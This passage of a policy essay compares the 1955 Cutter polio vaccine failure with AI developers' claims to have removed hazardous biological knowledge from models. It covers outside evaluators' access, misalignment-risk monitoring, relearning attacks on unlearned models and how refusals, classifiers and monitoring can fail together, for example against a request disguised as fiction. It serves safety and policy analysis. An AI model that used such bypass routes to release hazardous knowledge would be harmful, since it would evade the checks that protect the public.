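These arrangements give outsiders much better access to records than the government had in April 1955. METR's staff at Anthropic can look for things that nobody chose to show them, whereas Workman's laboratory saw only what the makers sent. An agreed scope is more restrictive, because a company that helps set it influences which questions the assessors ask. Under either arrangement, the company still decides whether to release the model. The outsiders' main power is to publish what they find, and a delay in publishing could matter a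 great deal if the company releases the model's weights in the meantime.

Better access can reveal weaknesses that public evidence does not, as METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Officials had a similar experience in May 1955, when they first saw the vaccine makers' full production histories.

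None of this work was designed to test whether a company had removed hazardous knowledge from a model, and no outside evaluator appears to have published a full check of such a claim. SecureBio came closest when it tested the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous in biology. But OpenAI did that training itself and left out the documents it had filtered, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the filter worked.

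Government institutes also have relevant experience. The UK's AI Security Institute helped O'Brien and colleagues build and test their data filter, and it supplied some of the attacks that Che and colleagues used on models that had undergone unlearning. Both were research projects on models that the researchers controlled. The institute began as a research body rather than a regulator, and it has tested companies' unreleased models by agreement with them. An institute in that position has less legal power over a model than Workman's laboratory had over a vaccine lot.

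### What a check on removal would need

The access an evaluator needs depends on the developer's claim. To check a claim about the model's outputs, the evaluator can prompt the finished model as a customer would, but needs many ways of prompting it and enough time to try them.

An evaluator checking that a developer removed hazardous documents from the training data needs the filter, its settings, a log of what it removed, and the documents that remained. The evaluator also has to choose its own sample. In the earlier example of a filter that missed 10,000 hazardous documents, about 1 in 92,000 of the remaining documents was hazardous. An evaluator who read 3,000 of these at random would have about a 3 percent chance of finding at least one, and would have to read about 275,000 for a 95 percent chance. It would do better to search the remaining text with a different filter, or to look closely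 at documents that the developer's filter barely let through.

Checking a capability claim requires access to a version of the model without refusals or other safeguards, and permission to train it further. The evaluator could choose the training text and settings and have the company run the job on its own computers, so the weights would not have to leave the company. But the evaluator should see the full results, including failed runs, and should be able to train the model on the documents the filter removed. For an open-weight model, all this has to happen before release, because afterwards anyone can do the same training.

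The retraining claim also requires a comparison model trained without the removed documents. For a very large model, the developer might have to train pairs of smaller models, one with the documents and one without, and let the evaluator choose the tests for both.

Companies have good reasons for caution in giving this access. A log of removed documents makes hazardous literature easier to find, and stolen weights could do more harm than the check prevents. But these risks are mainly reasons to have the evaluator work on the company's machines under its security rules. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests a company can give outsiders that kind of access, and a government institute could use staff with security clearances. The cost of comparison models is harder to avoid.

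### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest rules of the three main jurisdictions that regulate the largest models. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to test them, including with adversarial methods, and to document the results. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must also document their training data, including how they filtered it, and give these records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Office could therefore ask for some of the evidence behind a developer's claim that it removed hazardous content from the data.

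The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers. The Act's voluntary code of practice asks companies to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Unlike a vaccine maker, which needed government approval for each lot, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before each release.

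California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that announced its filter had worked could break this law if it knew the filter had failed, but might be able to rely on the exception if it had never checked.

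SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to share the reports regularly with their directors and officers. This is meant to keep warnings from stopping at one superior, as Eddy's results did.

Amendments brought the requirements of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, close to those of California's law. The act creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. As signed, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws specifically requires anyone outside the company to verify before release that hazardous content is gone.

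### The Gottsdanker case

When checks fail, the injured can go to court. Anne Gottsdanker, aged five, and James Phipps, aged 15 months, developed polio after receiving Cutter's vaccine, and their families sued. The 1958 trial lasted 27 days. Time reported that the negligence argument became a contest between two eminent scientists. Salk defended the straight-line calculation in a 142-page deposition and said that other makers could have produced safe vaccine at the time. Wendell Stanley, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, replied that the process often departed from the line, and called the safety tests of the time "grossly inadequate" in light of later knowledge.

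If Stanley was right, a careful company could still have released live virus. The jury voted 10 to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent. It still awarded the two families a total of $147,300, by a vote of 11 to 1, because the judge had told it that a seller implicitly guarantees that its product is fit to be sold and fit for its purpose. A seller can break this guarantee, called an implied warranty, without being careless. The jurors protested that the law was "extremely harsh". Another 44 people were preparing claims worth about $10 million.

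Cutter appealed, and the California District Court of Appeal upheld the awards in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). The main legal obstacle was that only a direct buyer could usually rely on an implied warranty, and the families had not bought anything from Cutter. Doctors had bought the vaccine from pharmacies. California had made an exception for food since a 1939 case in which a woman successfully sued the maker of a sandwich her husband had bought. The court saw no reason to treat vaccine differently, since it too was made to enter the human body. If anything, the case for protection was stronger, because the digestive system can reject some swallowed poisons but cannot protect against an injection.

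Cutter also pointed to the leaflet packed with the vaccine, which stated that the company had followed the government's requirements. The court did not accept this as a disclaimer, noting that the leaflet omitted the word "minimum", which the government used to describe those requirements. The leaflet also stated that formaldehyde had inactivated the virus, which supported the guarantee instead of limiting it.

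Cutter's broadest argument was that strict liability would slow the development of new medicines. The court said this argument might have force against a guarantee that a medicine would cure or a vaccine would protect, but had little against a guarantee only that the product would "not actively cause the very disease it was designed to prevent." It added that if public policy required an exception for vaccines, the legislature should create one.

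In 1986, after lawsuits had driven several companies out of vaccine production, Congress set up a no-fault scheme to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines and limited their right to sue. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court declined to apply strict liability to the design of prescription drugs, partly because it feared that doing so would delay new ones. The court kept strict liability for manufacturing defects, which would include live virus in a vaccine that should have had none.

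### How far the rule could reach AI

The Gottsdanker ruling would be hard to apply to a model like gpt-oss. The court held that a manufacturer gives an implied warranty only if it has sold the product to someone, and OpenAI gave the weights away. But California courts soon stopped relying on warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a defective power tool, the state's supreme court made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, whatever the terms of the sale.

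A court would then have to decide whether a model's answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, though it suggested that software that failed to work as designed might be different. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Hazardous instructions look more like the contents of a book, but a plaintiff could argue that the defect was a filter or safeguard that did not work.

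Causation would be harder to prove against an AI developer than it was against Cutter. The vaccine infected the children directly, and lot numbers tied the cases to particular batches. Someone injured by a weapon would have to show that the attacker used the model and could not easily have managed without it. The developer would also argue that it should not be liable for another person's crime, or for a model that the attacker had retrained.

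Liability also depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect usually means that one item differs from what its maker intended, like a contaminated lot among clean ones. Every copy of a model is the same, so a court may treat hazardous knowledge as a design defect. Plaintiffs then often have to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the case more like a negligence case. They might avoid this if the developer had stated that the knowledge was gone, because every copy would then differ from the developer's description.

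The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, and the developer's liability does not shrink because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and lawyers may well disagree about whether that covers model weights a company publishes to promote its business.

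The directive also allows a defence that Cutter did not have. In most cases, a maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although individual countries may exclude this defence. Cutter would have had difficulty using it, because soon after the recall laboratories found live virus in all six suspect sub-lots using methods that already existed. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty if a published relearning test could have revealed the hazardous knowledge before release and the developer had chosen not to run it.

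## How far the vaccine case is a precedent for AI

Courts can make a developer pay damages after someone is hurt, but many people want AI models checked before release, and they often cite drug regulation as the example to follow. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said developers should have to prove a powerful model safe before releasing it. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wants independent evaluators to assess the evidence, as they do for a new drug. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) had already looked for lessons in the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval regulation, which would require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but it says governments should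 make several preparations first.

Writers have also drawn lessons from the Cutter incident for other products. *Boldly Remember Where We Have Already Been* uses it as a warning about developing COVID-19 vaccines in haste. No author seems to have applied it to AI models. Built from the 1955 record, the argument would have four premises:

- In 1955 officials accepted a claim of removal on partial records and weak tests.
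- Fuller records and stronger tests would have caught the failure.
- A claim that a developer removed hazardous content from a model has the same structure: the residue is hidden, the maker holds the evidence, and the harm comes after release.
- Where the structure is the same, similar checks make sense.

### What officials relied on in 1955

The first premise leaves out the field trial, the evidence that persuaded people most. The trial's analysts had looked for the signs that later showed Cutter's vaccine was unsafe. The Public Health Service reported that they found no excess of paralysis in the four weeks after injection, and no tendency for it to begin in one particular part of the body. In its defence, the agency said that procedures which had seemed sound a few months earlier had to change as new data came in.

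This is a fair defence of the officials, but the premise can be true even if no one was foolish. More accurately, officials treated good evidence about two companies' vaccine as evidence about Cutter's.

In that form, the premise also applies to an AI developer that relies on a filtering experiment with a much smaller model. Even if the experiment is excellent, someone still has to show that its result holds for the larger model.

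### Whether better checks would have caught Cutter's vaccine

The second premise can be criticized as hindsight. Treanor writes that most disasters come from several failures acting together, and that not all of them are predictable. The laboratories that found live virus in all six suspect sub-lots after the recall already knew which company's vaccine to suspect. A laboratory with 40 apparently normal lots to clear in two weeks might have done less testing, or might have dismissed a single positive result as a mistake.

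We also can't be sure what officials would have done with fuller records. In March 1954 they knew that four experimental lots had failed, but they went ahead with the trial after ten clean ones. With fuller records, they would have stopped Cutter only if they had also kept the rule that a maker must produce a long run of safe lots. But other makers were also finding live virus late in the process, so the rule would probably have held back some harmless vaccine.

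Even so, the premise is probably true of the two production lots that caused most of the cases, because they contained enough live virus to be detected in modest samples. The Public Health Service considered the tissue culture test more sensitive than the monkey test if laboratories used a large enough sample and controlled the conditions closely. The premise is much less certain for a lightly contaminated lot.

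The case for fuller records is stronger than the case for more testing because it depends less on hindsight. Cutter already knew how many of its lots had failed, and officials could have found out by asking. AI developers have less excuse for inadequate testing than the vaccine makers had, because researchers have already published relearning tests that expose shallow unlearning.

### The virus that no test looked for

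Even a very sensitive test for live poliovirus would have missed another virus in the same vaccine. In 1960 Ben Sweet and Maurice Hilleman reported that the monkey kidney cells used to make polio vaccine could carry SV40, a previously unknown monkey virus. The Institute of Medicine's *Immunization Safety Review* (2002) explains that formaldehyde treatment was less effective against SV40 than against poliovirus, so some SV40 could survive it.

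SV40 usually infects rhesus monkeys without visible signs. Researchers noticed it because contaminated vaccine damaged kidney cells from African green monkeys. A laboratory that looked for damage in rhesus cells could have followed all of the stricter rules of May 1955 and still passed vaccine containing live SV40.

Scientists later tested stored samples of vaccine that Americans had received from May to July 1955, when those rules came in. Other researchers used the results to estimate that 10 to 30 percent of injected polio vaccine had contained live SV40. About 98 million Americans had been vaccinated by 1961, which would mean roughly 10 to 30 million were exposed.

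Bernice Eddy, who had tested Cutter's samples in 1954, was among the first to show that the virus caused tumours in hamsters. It is less clear whether it harmed people. One study that the Institute of Medicine reviewed compared Americans born at different times. The rate of ependymoma, a rare brain tumour, was 1.06 times as high among those exposed as infants as among the unexposed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.63. For mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs and other organs, the ratio was 3.00, but there were so few cases that the interval ran from 0.67 to 13.11.

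According to the National Academies' summary, the committee concluded that the studies gave evidence of no increased cancer risk but were too flawed to settle the question. One flaw was that nobody knew exactly who had received contaminated vaccine. If SV40 did no harm, that was luck, because the release tests gave no protection against it.

From 1961 the American government required makers to test new lots for SV40. It did not recall older lots that might contain the virus, and doctors may have used them until early 1963. Makers also switched to kidney cells from African green monkeys. More than 20 years later, scientists found that these cells carried a monkey relative of HIV that does not infect humans, according to *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*.

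An AI developer can make the same kind of mistake. O'Brien and colleagues based both their filter's word list and their main test on the WMDP biology questions. This was sensible for an experiment, but if the question writers had all overlooked a dangerous technique, the filter could have let it through and the test would not have covered it. A developer should therefore name the hazards it looked for, because a clean result is not evidence that any others were removed.

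The stored samples are also a useful precedent. Scientists could estimate the extent of the contamination because they still had vaccine from 1955. A developer can likewise keep each released model's weights, its training data and the documents the filter removed, so that researchers can later test for hazards identified after release.

### Where knowledge differs from a virus

Two parts of the third premise apply fairly well to AI. Hazardous knowledge can be as hard to detect in a model as live virus was in a vial, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* compares the AI market with the drug industry before the FDA existed, when companies disclosed little about their products. It credits the FDA with making companies invest in research and documentation, which gradually improved public understanding of how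 drugs work.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because any competent research group can download one and try to retrain it. But the group can do this only after release, when attackers can do the same.

The comparison is weaker on how the harm happens. Live virus in a vaccine could paralyse a child without anyone intending harm, and could then spread to the child's family. Hazardous knowledge left in a model causes harm only if someone decides to use it, and nearly all users never will. A model that retains seriously hazardous knowledge may therefore never hurt anyone, whereas a badly contaminated vaccine lot was almost certain to hurt some of the people who received it.

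This difference makes harm less likely, but it also makes early warning harder. In 1955 officials needed only six cases to suspect one company's vaccine. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack may leave no trace connecting the attack to the model, and the attack itself could be the first visible sign of the hazard. Several years without a known incident would therefore be weak evidence that the hazard was gone. Officials could rely on surveillance when the vaccine's release tests failed, but the developer of an open-weight model would have much less to rely on if its own tests failed.

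Another objection is that an attacker could find the same information elsewhere. What matters for public safety is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what already exists. In a simple form:

extra attacks per year = N × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Suppose N, the number of people who seriously attempt an attack in a year, is 200, and the model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The model then adds 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years. If libraries and websites already give each person a 2.9 in 10,000 chance without the model, it adds only one attack every 500 years. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that the amount of hazardous knowledge in a model does not determine how much danger it adds.

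The wide availability of hazardous information is a serious objection to treating every trace left in a model as an emergency. The objection is weaker than it may look, because someone who has found a document may still need a model to explain it. It also does not excuse a developer for falsely claiming to have removed the information. A developer that thinks the information is harmless because it is so widely available can say that instead.

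Vaccine regulators also considered comparative risk. The Public Health Service wrote in June 1955 that any preventive substance carries some risk, which must be "negligible in comparison with the hazard" of a disease like polio. But most people who took the risk of the vaccine also stood to gain its protection, whereas the victims of an attack planned with a model's help might never have used the model.

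The lack of an agreed harmful dose is a bigger problem for the comparison. Laboratories in 1955 did not know exactly how sensitive a child was to poliovirus, but they could count infectious doses in a culture. Hazardous knowledge has no such unit, so nobody can convert the difference between scores of 30 and 35 percent on a set of biology questions into a number of expected injuries. OpenAI chose its own High threshold, which is a judgement expressed in words. Regulators therefore cannot copy the numerical limits of vaccine control. They can ask for comparisons, such as how much more training an attacker needs with a treated model than with an untreated one, but these measure the attacker's effort and not the harm.

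### Withdrawing a vaccine and withdrawing a model

Cutter's recall was quick, but it could protect only people who had not yet received the vaccine. An AI developer's ability to recall a model depends on how it released the model.

| | Cutter's vaccine | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping further use | Recall of unused vials | The company can switch the model off | The company cannot stop it |
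| Repairing the product | Only by making new lots | The company can change it for every user | Only for users who install the new version |
| Learning of a failure | Cases of polio, traced by lot number | The company's monitoring, and outside reports | Mainly outside reports |
| Harm already under way | Recall came too late | Users keep the answers they have copied | Users keep the answers and the model |

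In most of these respects, the vaccine falls between a hosted model and one with published weights. A company that finds hazardous content left in a hosted model can block that subject the same day, but if it has published the weights, it can only warn people, and attackers may learn from the warning where to look.

The comparison therefore supports a stricter check on open-weight models than on hosted ones. A staged release reduces the difference only if the developer would withhold the weights after a bad result. Regulators may leave a suspect product in use even when they could recall it, as they did in 1961 with polio vaccine lots suspected of SV40 contamination.

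### What the delay cost in 1955

The fourth premise is that the benefits of checks outweigh their drawbacks, and in 1955 the drawbacks were serious because the vaccine worked. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had preliminary results from the first year of general use. In New York State, the rate of paralytic polio was 4.0 per 100,000 among almost 450,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 among 282,000 unvaccinated children. Across the areas that had reported, the rate among unvaccinated children ranged from two to more than five times the rate among vaccinated children.

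Langmuir and colleagues warned that incomplete vaccination histories and inconsistent diagnoses might have biased these figures. They looked for independent confirmation in the ages of polio patients in 33 states. Most of the vaccinated children were seven or eight years old, and paralytic polio was unusually rare at those two ages. In 1952, before the vaccine, there was no clear dip at those ages.

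The delay in vaccination may well have led to more children being paralysed than the contaminated vaccine did. By late August, 13.5 million fewer people had received the vaccine than originally planned. If they all missed the benefit seen in New York, 16.9 fewer cases per 100,000, the shortfall led to about 2,300 cases of paralysis. If the true benefit was only a quarter of that, the shortfall led to about 570, still more than the 158 paralytic cases linked to Cutter's vaccine. These estimates are rough. Some of the shortfall might have happened anyway, and people vaccinated late in the summer would have gained less that year.

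Most of this harm came from stopping vaccination with every company's product, reviewing the plants and introducing new tests during the polio season, rather than from recalling Cutter's vaccine. Officials had been receiving records since January. If those records had included the failed lots, officials could have reviewed the problem in the winter, when a delay would have done far less harm. The figures are therefore a stronger argument against late checks than against checks in general.

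The longer record is also reassuring about strict rules, because the reforms after the Cutter incident slowed the vaccine for some months but did not stop it. According to the Institute of Medicine, the United States had more than 20,000 cases of paralytic polio in 1952 and only 61 in 1965.

### Delay and approval for AI models

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a treatment. A pill has a specific use, but a model can help with medical scans, drug research, fraud detection and much else, and an approval process would delay all of these. The article also notes that models often last only 10 to 15 months before being replaced, so a three-month review would take up 20 to 30 percent of that time.

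This is a good argument against a slow general review, but its comparison with medicine is too strong. Vaccine was scarce in 1955, so a missing dose usually meant an unprotected child. People waiting for a new model can generally use the previous one or a competitor's. If similar models are already so widely available that a new one adds little danger, people usually lose little by waiting for it.

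Checking one removal claim is also a much narrower task than approving a whole model. The longest relearning runs on the filtered models took about 17 hours. Testing a large model would require more computing power and several kinds of attack, but the developer could start testing a nearly finished version while it did its other work. It could also offer the model as a hosted service while testing continued on the weights it intended to publish.

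Some writers worry as much about badly chosen rules as about delay. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, with past regulation that failed to prevent the expected harm or caused new problems. It recommends technical expertise and adaptable rules. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) draws on other accidents, including the overdoses that patients received in the 1980s from the Therac-25, a radiation machine with faulty software. It argues for regulating AI before a disaster, because the public might otherwise overreact as it did to nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island. In the vaccine case, the nationwide suspension of May 1955 was closer to such an overreaction than the recall was.

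The American government has ruled out a licensing system for now. In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licences (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

The Cutter incident is poor evidence for relying on licensing alone. Cutter had a licence, and a government laboratory that could refuse any lot had cleared its vaccine. The officials lacked a good enough test and information about failed lots. A regulator that approves AI models but sees only the results the developer chooses to share could make the same mistake.

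### Relying on several safeguards

Developers can also reply that they do not need to remove everything. A hosted model can have refusal training, limits on who may use it, classifiers that block dangerous answers, and staff who monitor for misuse. Suppose that a dangerous request gets past the refusals 10 percent of the time, past a classifier 5 percent of the time and past monitoring 20 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance that it gets past all three is:

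0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

That is one request in a thousand, even if the model still has all the hazardous knowledge. Requiring proof of complete removal as well might add little safety and could make the model less useful for legitimate virology.

But the failures may not be independent. If a request disguised as fiction gets past the model's refusals, it may get past the classifier and the monitoring for the same reason. In the worst case, every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the other two, and the chance of getting past all three is 5 percent, 50 times higher than if the failures were independent. The vaccine's safeguards were the formaldehyde treatment, the maker's tests and the government's review. They were also less independent than they looked, because the review relied mostly on the maker's record of the treatment and tests.

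For a hosted model, several safeguards can be a reasonable alternative to completely removing hazardous knowledge, provided the developer tests each one with the others switched off. SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's model revealed a weakness in the refusals only when the classifiers were off. The developer should claim that the safeguards work together, not that the knowledge is gone.

This alternative is mostly unavailable for an open-weight model, because users can strip out the safeguards. In the example, all three failure rates rise to nearly 100 percent, leaving only whatever protection the developer achieved by removing the knowledge.

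### The parts of the precedent that survive

The demand for complete records is the lesson from the Cutter incident that applies best to AI. It is based on the gap between what Cutter knew and what officials knew, so it does not depend on how a virus spreads or how sensitive a test is. It also takes little time to meet if developers keep the records as they work. It is reasonable to ask an AI developer that says it removed hazardous content how many versions failed its tests and what it did about them.

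The vaccine case still supports stronger tests for AI models, but only within limits. The retests of Cutter's vaccine suggest that careful testing can catch a large residue of live virus, and the SV40 contamination shows that it can miss a whole class of hazard. This supports attacking the finished model with the best methods available and stating which hazards the testers looked for. It does not support setting a numerical pass mark like those for vaccines, or concluding that a model is safe because it passed.

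How much testing to require should depend on how the model is released. The vaccine case is a strong precedent for open-weight models but a fairly weak one for hosted models with other safeguards, because the company can correct a mistake in a hosted model. Most of the differences between an open-weight model and the vaccine strengthen the case for checking before release. The main exception is marginal risk, since even a complete failure to remove the hazardous content may matter little if the model would add almost nothing to what an attacker can already do.
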